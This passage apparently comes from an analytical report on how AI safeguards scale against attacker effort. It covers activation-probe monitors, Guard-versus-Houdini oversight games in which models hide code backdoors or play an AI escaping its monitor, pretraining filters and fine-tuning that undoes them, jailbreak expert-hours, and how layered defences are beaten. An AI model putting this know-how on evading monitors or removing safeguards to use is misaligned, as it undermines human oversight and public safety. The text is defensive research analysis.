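In the final version, an all-layer probe checks every exchange. It adds almost no compute because the model has already computed the activations. Suspicious exchanges go to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier, which detect somewhat different things. This system used 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. If the original system's 23% overhead is a fair starting point, the new overhead is under 1%. In a trial on production traffic, where it did not block exchanges, the new system flagged 0.05% of them, compared with 0.38% for the original system.

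Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version and found no single attack that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. That is far better evidence than a score on a fixed test set, but it only shows that the system withstood that much effort. Paid testers had also failed to find such an attack on the earlier two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty programme later found some with automated tools and a great deal of work.

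The vulnerability counts are not enough to determine whether these classifiers change the slope of attack success against attack effort. The 2024 study of repeated attempts predicted that input and output filters would change it, but testing this would require measuring success rates at several levels of effort. The experiments did not vary the size of the guarded model either.

More capable models may weaken monitors that read only text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises monitors that inspect activations. Some already run in production, using tools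 that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### A weaker model overseeing a stronger one

An overseer that is a separate model faces a different scaling problem, because the capability gap between it and the model it oversees can grow. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied this with games between a Guard, which tries to oversee, and a Houdini, which tries to escape oversight. Each of 14 language models played both roles, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o.

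Each model got separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini on the Elo scale used in chess. The chance that a Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so the logarithm of the Guard's odds is (E_G − E_H)/400. Engels and colleagues plotted these ratings against a general rating of each model, taken from a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected a flat stretch where a model is too weak to play, then a rising straight line, and then another flat stretch where extra ability no longer helps. On these plots, a slope is the number of game points gained per point of general ability, and not the exponent of a power law.

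The four games were:

- *Mafia*: five villagers (Guards) try to identify the one secret killer among them (Houdini) by discussion and voting.
- *Debate*: two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard judges which is right.
- *Backdoor Code*: Houdini hides a malfunction in a working program, and the Guard inspects the code.
- *Wargames*: Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates what happens.

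| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises, more steeply than Houdini's | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but that figure is the least impressive because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

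Wargames had the lowest success rate even though its slopes favoured the Guard. Favourable slopes are not enough if the Guard starts from a weak position, just as a good exponent cannot make up for a very bad constant.

The slopes also determine what a gap means. If a Guard has general rating g, a Houdini has general rating h, and m_G and m_H are the slopes of their lines, then the logarithm of the Guard's odds is

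(constant + m_G·g − m_H·h) / 400

A stronger Houdini hurts the Guard only through m_H, which is close to zero in Debate and Wargames. A weaker Guard hurts only through m_G. So the same 400-point gap can have different effects depending on which of the two models moved, and a single success rate per gap holds only for a particular starting point. (Panfilov and colleagues likewise found that the gap in ability between attacker and target mattered for jailbreaks.)

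The success rates in the table are estimates for *nested oversight*. A trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next, until the chain reaches the target. Splitting the gap between the first model and the target into n steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues multiplied the chances of success at each step and chose the n with the highest product.

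Their formula shows when this helps. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and the total gap is 400 points.

| Steps | Even game between equally able models | Guard favoured by 400 points between equally able models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52% |

If the game is even, a single step is best because each extra step adds another chance to fail. If the game favours the Guard, two steps are better than one or four. The multiplication is valid only if the steps fail independently. If one compromised overseer could help the next model in the chain to escape, the true figures would be lower.

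The estimates at 400 points also go beyond the data. The general ratings of the 14 models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the straight lines and assumed that they never level off.

For Backdoor Code, that assumption looks doubtful. Stronger Houdinis did better because their backdoors more often worked as programs. The Guard was at least as likely to catch a working backdoor from a strong model as one from a weak model. Once nearly every backdoor works, Houdini can't improve much more in this way, so its line should then flatten, which would make 10.0% too pessimistic. The line would rise again if a model learned to write subtler backdoors, but none of the models tested showed that ability.

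## Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can remove text on a dangerous subject before pretraining so that the model never learns it, whereas monitors and overseers deal with a model that may already know how to do harm. On the removed subject, filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as both get larger, so filtering changes the slope. But in the language models tested so far, larger filtered models have needed hardly any more text to learn the subject again than smaller ones.

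### Documents and tokens

The simplest filter deletes whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares this with filtering individual tokens. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, because models small enough to train repeatedly know too little about weapons to measure how much the filter removes. They wanted models that were bad at medicine but still good at everything else, including biology, the field closest to it.

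The researchers trained models from scratch at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on a collection of educational web pages. The training data grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew about 890-fold from the smallest model to the largest.

The researchers first labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated several medical features, and included neighbouring tokens with weaker activity. Labelling the whole collection this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to imitate the labels.

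Filtering by whole documents removes a lot of harmless text and leaves medical passages scattered through the rest. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but about half of the tokens in those documents were not medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so most documents with medical tokens were not flagged.

Token filtering came in two forms. With *loss masking*, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With *removal*, a placeholder replaces each medical token in the input.

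### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on medical articles. For a filtered model trained with compute C, they estimated the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss. The *compute slowdown* is S = C/C_b. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size, it was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal, so the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

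The paper gives numbers only for the largest size, but its plot shows the slowdown rising with size for both kinds of filtering. To see why this means a change in slope, suppose that medical loss is A·C^(−α) for unfiltered models and A′·C^(−α′) for filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal gives

S = (A′/A)^(1/α)·C^(1 − α′/α)

If filtering changed only the constant, α′ would equal α, the power of C would disappear, and the slowdown would be the same at every size. A slowdown that grows with compute requires α′ to be smaller than α. Rathi and Radford's fits agree, with a smaller exponent on medicine for the filtered models. (A floor in the filtered models' loss would also make the slowdown grow.)

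The change in slope depends on the slowdown at the smallest size. The table shows this change for token removal under four assumed starting slowdowns, taking the final slowdown as exactly 7,000.

| Assumed slowdown at 61 million parameters | Filtered slope as a share of the unfiltered slope | Slowdown with 100 times the largest model's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 600,000 |
| 100 | 37% | 125,000 |
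| 1,000 | 71% | 26,000 |
| 7,000 | 100% (constant only) | 7,000 |

The starting value must have been at least about 8, because the filtered models' medical loss fell as they grew, and a lower starting value would have made it rise. For document filtering, the slowdown grew at most 30-fold as compute grew 890-fold, so the filtered models kept at least half of the original slope.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the compute would have about 22 million parameters, but the smallest model in the series has 61 million, so the estimate seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below its measured range. A moderate difference in loss can also produce a large slowdown. If α were 0.1, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 2.4 times as high.

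Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, also found a gap between filtered and unfiltered models that grew with model size. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it, while the score on other proteins rose by about 0.23 either way. Maiwald and colleagues add that a 2026 study by Roland and colleagues found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

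### The cost to other subjects

Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. On open-ended medical questions, one token-filtered model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The token-filtered models gave ten times fewer correct answers to these questions according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times fewer according to a figure caption.

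The researchers also varied how much text they removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, on models with 521 million parameters. When both methods reduced performance in medicine by the same amount, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did. However, removing more text made the models worse at everything.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a later set of experiments with the same medical stand-in, shows the harm to biology more clearly. In a billion-parameter model with 20% of tokens removed, document filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27 and on biology questions by 0.44, while token filtering raised them by 3.04 and 1.01. Token filtering raised the medical loss more than twice as much, but with both methods the biology loss rose about a third as much as the medical loss. A developer who filtered out dangerous virology would probably also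 make the model noticeably worse at ordinary biology.

Safety filtering may also hurt model performance more as developers run short of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that when compute is plentiful and data is limited, using no quality filter can work best. That result concerns filters that remove badly written or uninformative text, but safety filters also reduce the amount of training data.

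### Fine-tuning on the removed subject

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it on the missing subject. In the largest test of this, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They aimed to remove biology knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8% to 9% of documents. The weaker one used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last phase of pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and general test scores did not fall.

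For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model after pretraining, with and without extra adversarial training on the model's internal activations. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Filtering held up better when the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology papers related to the removed subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this tampering for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and the researchers describe filtering as a more than tenfold improvement. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

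The attack is still cheap in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since their attack data is part of a collection of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. A data shortage would stop protecting a model once someone shared a suitable dataset.

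O'Brien and colleagues tested one model size, so their results don't show how the effect of filtering changes with scale. Rathi and Radford tested several sizes and compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of the unwanted subject. Relative to RMU, recovering the unfiltered model's medical loss at 1.8 billion parameters took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal, three times as many after loss masking and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. As a share of pretraining compute, the fine-tuning needed fell with model size for every method, and fastest for RMU.

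The share falls partly because pretraining compute, the denominator, grew so quickly. Glarou and Jaggi report the absolute number of fine-tuning tokens, in millions. They applied RMU on top of document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
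| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Document filtering became slightly easier to undo as models grew. Token filtering became slightly harder to undo, but the increase in difficulty at the largest size coincided with a stricter filter, which removed 20% of tokens instead of 15%. Against this attack, the benefit of token filtering looks much more like a constant than its compute slowdown would suggest.

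The two results are compatible because they involve different ways of learning. The slowdown reflects how little medicine a model learns from the text that the filter left in. The fine-tuning test measures how quickly the model learns once someone gives it medical text, and larger models tend to learn more from each example. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much compute to teach the model medicine.

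For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues found that the larger gap outweighed the faster learning. Full recovery on one group of viral proteins took about 0.4 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Computing for the 3-billion-parameter model came to less than $80. Part of the increase occurs because bigger models need more computation per token. The number of tokens needed rose roughly two- to fourfold from 150 million to 650 million parameters, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a rise from 650 million to 3 billion.

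The last column of the table is the best evidence for a change in slope on the fine-tuning axis. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of them. With the settings held fixed, the fine-tuning needed to undo this *suppression* rose fourfold between 113 million and 521 million parameters, a slope of about 0.9 in tokens. At a billion parameters, with a gentler setting, it took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. The harm to biology performance at that size was 0.59, between the figures for the two filters. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens, and each model was pretrained only once.

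Here 0.1 million tokens undid document filtering, while the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 305 million. The most likely reason is that the two studies tested recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did, and a model can get much of the way there by learning the articles' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts, which a model has to learn more or less one at a time. Their models were also larger, and the filtering had removed a different subject.

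### Data that the filter misses

Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by flipping some of its labels at random. Small increases in the error rate greatly reduced the slowdown when the classifier was accurate, but had less effect when it was already poor. A developer can partly compensate for a poor classifier by removing anything that looks even slightly medical, but this also removes more harmless text. A filter switched on 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than one used from the start.

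Missed data could eventually stop the slowdown from growing. Suppose that a filter always lets through 1% of medical text, and that a model's medical skill depends only on how much medical text it has read. The filtered model then has the skill of an unfiltered one trained on 1/100 as much data. Because compute grows as the square of the data in these experiments, the slowdown is a constant factor of 10,000 across model sizes. Small models may show a smaller slowdown because most of what they learn about medical text is ordinary English, which the filter doesn't remove. If so, the slowdown should stop growing once models have learned ordinary English.

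Larger models could also learn more from the dangerous material that filters miss. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might work better as models grow, but only up to a point, after which it might work worse because very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from a few missed examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an open question. The experiments that compare several model sizes only go up to about 5 billion parameters, far below the largest commercial models.

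*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that relies less on perfect labels. Training steers what the model learns from labelled dangerous text into a designated set of weights, which the developer then deletes. Unlabelled dangerous text mostly changes the same weights, and the method removed dangerous knowledge better than filtering when some labels were wrong.

### Knowledge in the prompt, and harmful behaviour

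A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. An agent with a search tool can fetch such text itself. The researchers point out that a person could run the same search, so the model might add little, although a model that can explain and combine what it finds could still help considerably.

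Filtering also seems better at keeping facts out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered out toxic or other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any special knowledge. It may even need examples of bad behaviour to recognise what it should avoid.

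Medical filtering did not cause this problem in Rathi and Radford's token-removal model. After training to refuse medical questions, it refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token removal makes refusal easier because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model can't do this with toxic text, which consists mostly of words it has seen in harmless contexts.

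## How long a defence lasts when attack budgets grow

If attackers' budgets keep growing, a developer who makes an attack a hundred times harder delays it but does not prevent it permanently. The length of the delay depends on how fast those budgets grow and whether the defence changed the constant or the slope.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that attackers can afford an effort of B today, that their budgets grow by a factor G every year, and that the attack needs an effort of n*. The defence fails after T years, when B·G^T reaches n*. Solving for T gives

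T = log(n* / B) / log G

A defence that multiplies the effort an attack requires by M, from n* to M·n*, delays the attack by log M / log G years when attack budgets grow by a factor of G each year. If M is 100 and budgets grow tenfold a year, the delay is two years, however hard the attack was to begin with.

For a power law with no floor, multiplying the constant C by m delays failure by log m / (α·log G) years, where α is the exponent and G is the factor by which attack budgets grow each year. If budgets grow tenfold a year, doubling C delays failure by about seven months when α is 0.5 and by three years when α is 0.1. In both cases, attackers still get through after a fixed delay.

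Halving the slope squares n*, as in the running example, where 16 examples became 256. Squaring n* doubles log n*, and therefore doubles the total time to failure, counted from when attackers had a budget of one attempt. The table is for an attack that needs 10,000 attempts with no defence, and for G = 10.

| Defence | Attempts needed | Years left if attackers can now afford 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
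|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^4 | 4 | 2 | already failed |
| Constant raised, for a multiplier of 100 | 10^6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Slope halved | 10^8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Slope quartered | 10^16 | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| Slope of zero, or a floor above the target | no number is enough | never fails | never fails | never fails |

If attackers can already make 100 attempts, two of the defence's original four years are used up. Halving the slope extends the total to eight years, so the remaining time triples from two years to six.

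Halving the slope adds more time than a multiplier of M only when the attack already needed more than M attempts. If the attack had needed only ten attempts, halving the slope would raise that to 100 and add one year, while a multiplier of 100 would still add two years.

Only a slope of zero, shown in the last row of the table, prevents failure, and only if C is above the level at which harm begins.

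### How fast budgets grow

Nobody publishes attackers' budgets, so any value of G is a stand-in. One candidate is the rate at which AI algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale and uses it to estimate this rate at about sixfold a year, meaning that a developer can reach the same capability one year later with a sixth of the computation.

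| Cost multiplier | Delay if G = 2 | G = 6 | G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 3 | 1.6 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |
| 40 | 5.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |

Several multipliers from earlier sections are near the top of this table. Longer reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts people needed to break o1-preview, and prompt injection took about three times as many attempts against Claude Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. At G = 6, those gains last about five and seven months respectively.

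The sixfold figure could be too low for an attacker, because it leaves out cheaper hardware, higher spending and better attack methods. Methods can improve suddenly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around an AI agent that does hacking tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the improved agent matched the old one's success rate with about 13% of the tokens, a 7.7-fold gain that exceeds a year's growth at G = 6.

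The figure could also be too high, because it describes the cost of training a model, whereas someone attacking a commercial chatbot pays for queries, accounts and perhaps an expert's time. An expert's available hours don't grow from year to year, so G for unaided human effort is close to 1 unless more people join in. G rises if AI systems can do the expert's work.

### A gain with every generation

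Developers do not stop after one improvement. Suppose that a new model comes out every τ years and each one multiplies the required effort by M. After t years the required effort has grown by M^(t/τ), while budgets have grown by G^t. On a plot of log effort against calendar time, both are straight lines. A series of one-off gains, none of which tilts the curve against attack effort, therefore adds up to a slope in time. It keeps pace if

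M ≥ G^τ

With G = 6 and a new model every six months, each generation has to multiply the attacker's effort by √6, or about 2.4.

A defence that improves slightly more slowly than attack budgets grow lasts much longer than one that stops improving. If the developer releases a model every six months and each one only doubles the effort an attack requires, that effort grows fourfold a year while budgets grow sixfold, so the defence's lead shrinks by a third each year. A hundredfold lead would then last more than 11 years, compared with 2.6 if the developer made no further improvements.

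However, the gains have to multiply to keep pace with attack budgets. Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours to find, and each new model adds another seven. The time required rises from 7 hours to 14, 21 and 28, so each model multiplies it by less than the one before. To keep pace with budgets that grow sixfold every two models, it would have to rise from 7 hours to 17, 42 and 103.

The series also protects only the newest model. The effort required to break each older model stays where it was at release, and attackers can keep using that model while it is available and capable enough for their purposes.

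### Expert time to break successive models

The UK AI Security Institute has published the closest thing to a series of measurements of how long defences last. Its experts look for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across many harmful requests without being redesigned for each one, and they have found one in every system they tested. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes of expert time on the earlier system and over seven hours on the later one, which the institute calls a 40-fold difference.

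If attack budgets grow sixfold a year (G = 6), safeguards would have needed only a 2.4-fold improvement to keep up over the half-year. A 40-fold gain offsets 2.1 years of budget growth, so the later system was about a year and a half ahead of what was needed. If safeguards improved 40-fold every half-year, they could keep up with budgets that grew 1,600-fold a year.

Two systems make a very short series, however, and newer results do not extend it neatly.

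| System | Requests | Expert effort to develop a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024 to 2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness |
| Later system, released six months after it | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours, with a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 | Cyberattacks | "Often" within hours, in every round of testing |

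The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figure from OpenAI's safety document for that model. The last two rows of the table concern cyberattacks, and the institute had found biology to be among the best-defended subjects, so the published figures fit two interpretations. If the rows are comparable despite the change of subject, defences jumped and then made no progress for about a year, which would mean that growing budgets were catching up. However, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. If cyberattack requests also took ten minutes in 2025, then six hours in 2026 is a 36-fold improvement.

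The test conditions also changed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave the institute the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of the model that checks for misuse, and live feedback from its classifiers. Real attackers have none of these, so they would probably need longer. Testers also improve with practice, which shortens the measured times even if the safeguards have not weakened.

A more basic problem is that these times measure how long it takes to discover a jailbreak, and only one person has to discover it. Once someone publishes the method, others can attack much faster, as the ten-minute result shows. The seven-hour search therefore protects a system only until publication, and attackers have to search again only after the developer fixes that weakness. If a developer takes a week to fix each jailbreak and finding the next one takes seven hours, an attacker who works one day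 a week nearly always has one that works.

Computation and expertise are also poor substitutes for each other. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the best jailbreak found, the model solved 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks while the safeguards were running, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. The institute's experts then found other jailbreaks within hours. A defence's multiplier can be large against one kind of effort and small against another, so each kind has its own G.

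GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows signs of another large gain. OpenAI reports that it refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8, between models released in the same summer. That drop is far larger than needed to offset growth in attack budgets over those months, but fixed tests favour newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the static jailbreak prompts were built to break earlier models, so those models were bound to score worse.

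Four private testing firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. That result sets a lower limit on the time needed to find one under those testers' conditions, but it doesn't give a multiplier. The same document plots how often Astra withstands all n attempts by attackers that adapt over several turns, as n varies. If OpenAI repeated that test with the same attackers on each new model, the results would show directly whether successive gains keep pace with attack budgets.

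Costs in dollars are easier still to compare with an attacker's budget. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, describes tests of what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks, under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Attackers can choose the model that costs least to jailbreak, and that cost could stay below $300 even if the average across developers rose steadily.

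### Limits on effort

The formula for delay assumes that an attacker with a larger budget can make more attempts. If something caps the attempts, a constant can be enough. The context window is one such cap for many-shot jailbreaking, although developers have raised it many times over. Rate limits and account bans are more promising, because a developer has less commercial reason to relax them for people who keep triggering its monitors.

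A ban changes what the attacker has to buy. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failed attempt gets the account banned with probability q. The chance of success before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)·q)

If p is 0.1% and q is 5%, each account has about a 2% chance of success, so the attacker uses about 51 accounts per success. A defence that divides p by ten raises that to about 500. The multiplier is still roughly ten, but it now applies to accounts, which a sixfold improvement in algorithms does not make six times cheaper. If the developer checks identities, the supply of accounts may hardly grow.

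OpenAI uses several versions of this. It can review an account that crosses a risk threshold, apply stricter refusals to it or ban it, and it requires people to apply for access to the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities. These measures don't restrain someone who has downloaded a model's weights, and a patient attacker can develop a jailbreak on another system before trying it on the protected one.

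A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of turns with the model, and OpenAI argues that the attacker's cost "increases exponentially" if every turn needs its own jailbreak. This is true only if a failure sends the attacker back to the start. Suppose a task takes 20 turns and each jailbreak works half the time. An attacker who can retry a failed turn needs about 40 attempts in all, while one who loses the account after any failure needs about a million (2^20) fresh starts. Strict bans could therefore turn a modest constant into an enormous one for long tasks. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage because it works on every turn, and some of the jailbreaks that the institute found in GPT-5.6 Sol did allow long hacking tasks.

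### Protection for a limited period

A defence may only need to delay attackers. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning that AI has a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it cheaply. During that time, people can fix vulnerable software, write rules and prepare in other ways. The institute doubts that safeguards can do much more than provide this time for a given capability, because building a model with that capability keeps getting cheaper, and eventually someone will release one without safeguards.

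The buffer before open models catch up is short for cyberattacks. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Once an open model catches up, an attacker can download it instead of jailbreaking the closed model. At G = 6, attack budgets grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 in four to seven months. Safeguards that are adequate at a closed model's release, with about a threefold margin over attack budgets, would therefore stay adequate until open models caught up.

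If open models will soon match a closed model's capability, it hardly matters how quickly the closed model's safeguards weaken as attack budgets grow. It matters more for capabilities that open models are slow to match, or that developers have kept out of open models through filtering, because the closed model's safeguards then have to last much longer.

### Several layers at once

Combining small multipliers can also produce a large one. If refusal training lets through one attempt in ten, and a monitor independently lets through one in ten of those, one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The two multipliers of 10 combine to make 100, and their delays add. At G = 10, each layer lasts one year alone, and the two last two years together.

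This depends on the layers failing on different inputs. Suppose 5% of attempts use a disguise, such as an unusual code, that neither layer recognises. Each layer can still let through 10% of all attempts, so testing the layers separately would give the same results as before. But together they let through 5.3%, and the multiplier is 19 instead of 100. An attacker who notices which attempts work will use only the disguise, and neither layer will stop those attempts.

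OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely. That should help with mistakes that come from the training data, but it helps less if some disguise is hard for any current system to read.

Layered defences are also easier to beat when attackers can tell which layer blocked them. Without that feedback, an attacker has to find a prompt that beats both layers at once, which takes about 100 tries if the layers fail independently. If a refusal from the model looks different from a block by the monitor, the attacker may be able to find a trick for each layer separately and then combine them, in about 10 + 10 tries, so the multipliers would add instead of multiplying. The testers of GPT-5.6 had this kind of feedback, which may partly explain why such a heavily layered system was broken within hours. A new kind of attack can also make every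 layer easier to beat at the same time. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

### When the attacker's ability grows

Attackers can gain ability as well as money. Panfilov and colleagues studied this with language models that tried to jailbreak other models, using the PAIR attack and a method called Crescendo, which leads up to the harmful request over several turns. They measured each model's capability by its score s on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, converted to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). The gap δ is the attacker's figure minus the target's. A typical target followed

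ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = 1.5·δ − 0.7

where ρ is the share of harmful requests that the attacker got answered within 25 attempts. An attacker as capable as its target succeeds on 33% of requests.

To turn this into a forecast, suppose that the best models gain one unit of log-odds a year, roughly the step from 62% to 82% on the test. (That rate is an assumption, chosen to keep the numbers simple.)

| Attacker and target | Now | After one year | After two years |
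|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker of fixed ability, against each year's new model | 33% | 10% | 2% |
| Each year's new model, against today's model | 33% | 69% | 91% |
| Each year's new model, against an equally new model | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The middle row uses the same delay calculation as before. The odds of breaking today's model grow by a factor of e^1.5, or 4.5, every year, and this factor is G here. A safeguard that cuts the odds tenfold therefore lasts log 10 / log 4.5 years, or about a year and a half. Switching between PAIR and Crescendo moved the curve sideways but barely changed its slope, so a better attack method of this type also acts as a constant, in the attacker's favour.

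Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them, and that stronger open models put older systems at risk. The forecast about humans looks doubtful so far. Human experts were still breaking GPT-5.6 Sol within hours in 2026. They also give people a fixed score of 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, but people learn from each success, share tricks and can use AI models themselves.

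The UK AI Security Institute also found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack in data from a public contest, where capability explained about 10% of the variation between models. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding of Panfilov and colleagues. The contest compared models from developers who had put very different amounts of work into safeguards, which can easily hide an effect of capability. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each target and left three early Llama models out of the general trend because those resisted even much stronger attackers. Both results suggest that work on safeguards can outweigh a large difference in capability.

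The risk to older systems seems more certain, because it requires only that attackers' models improve while the target stays the same. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. A company that hosts its own model can then strengthen or retire it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. An open-weight model's resistance to clever prompts may not matter much anyway, since the researchers prepared their attackers by removing the safeguards from 22 open models, training each on fewer than about 1,500 harmful examples.
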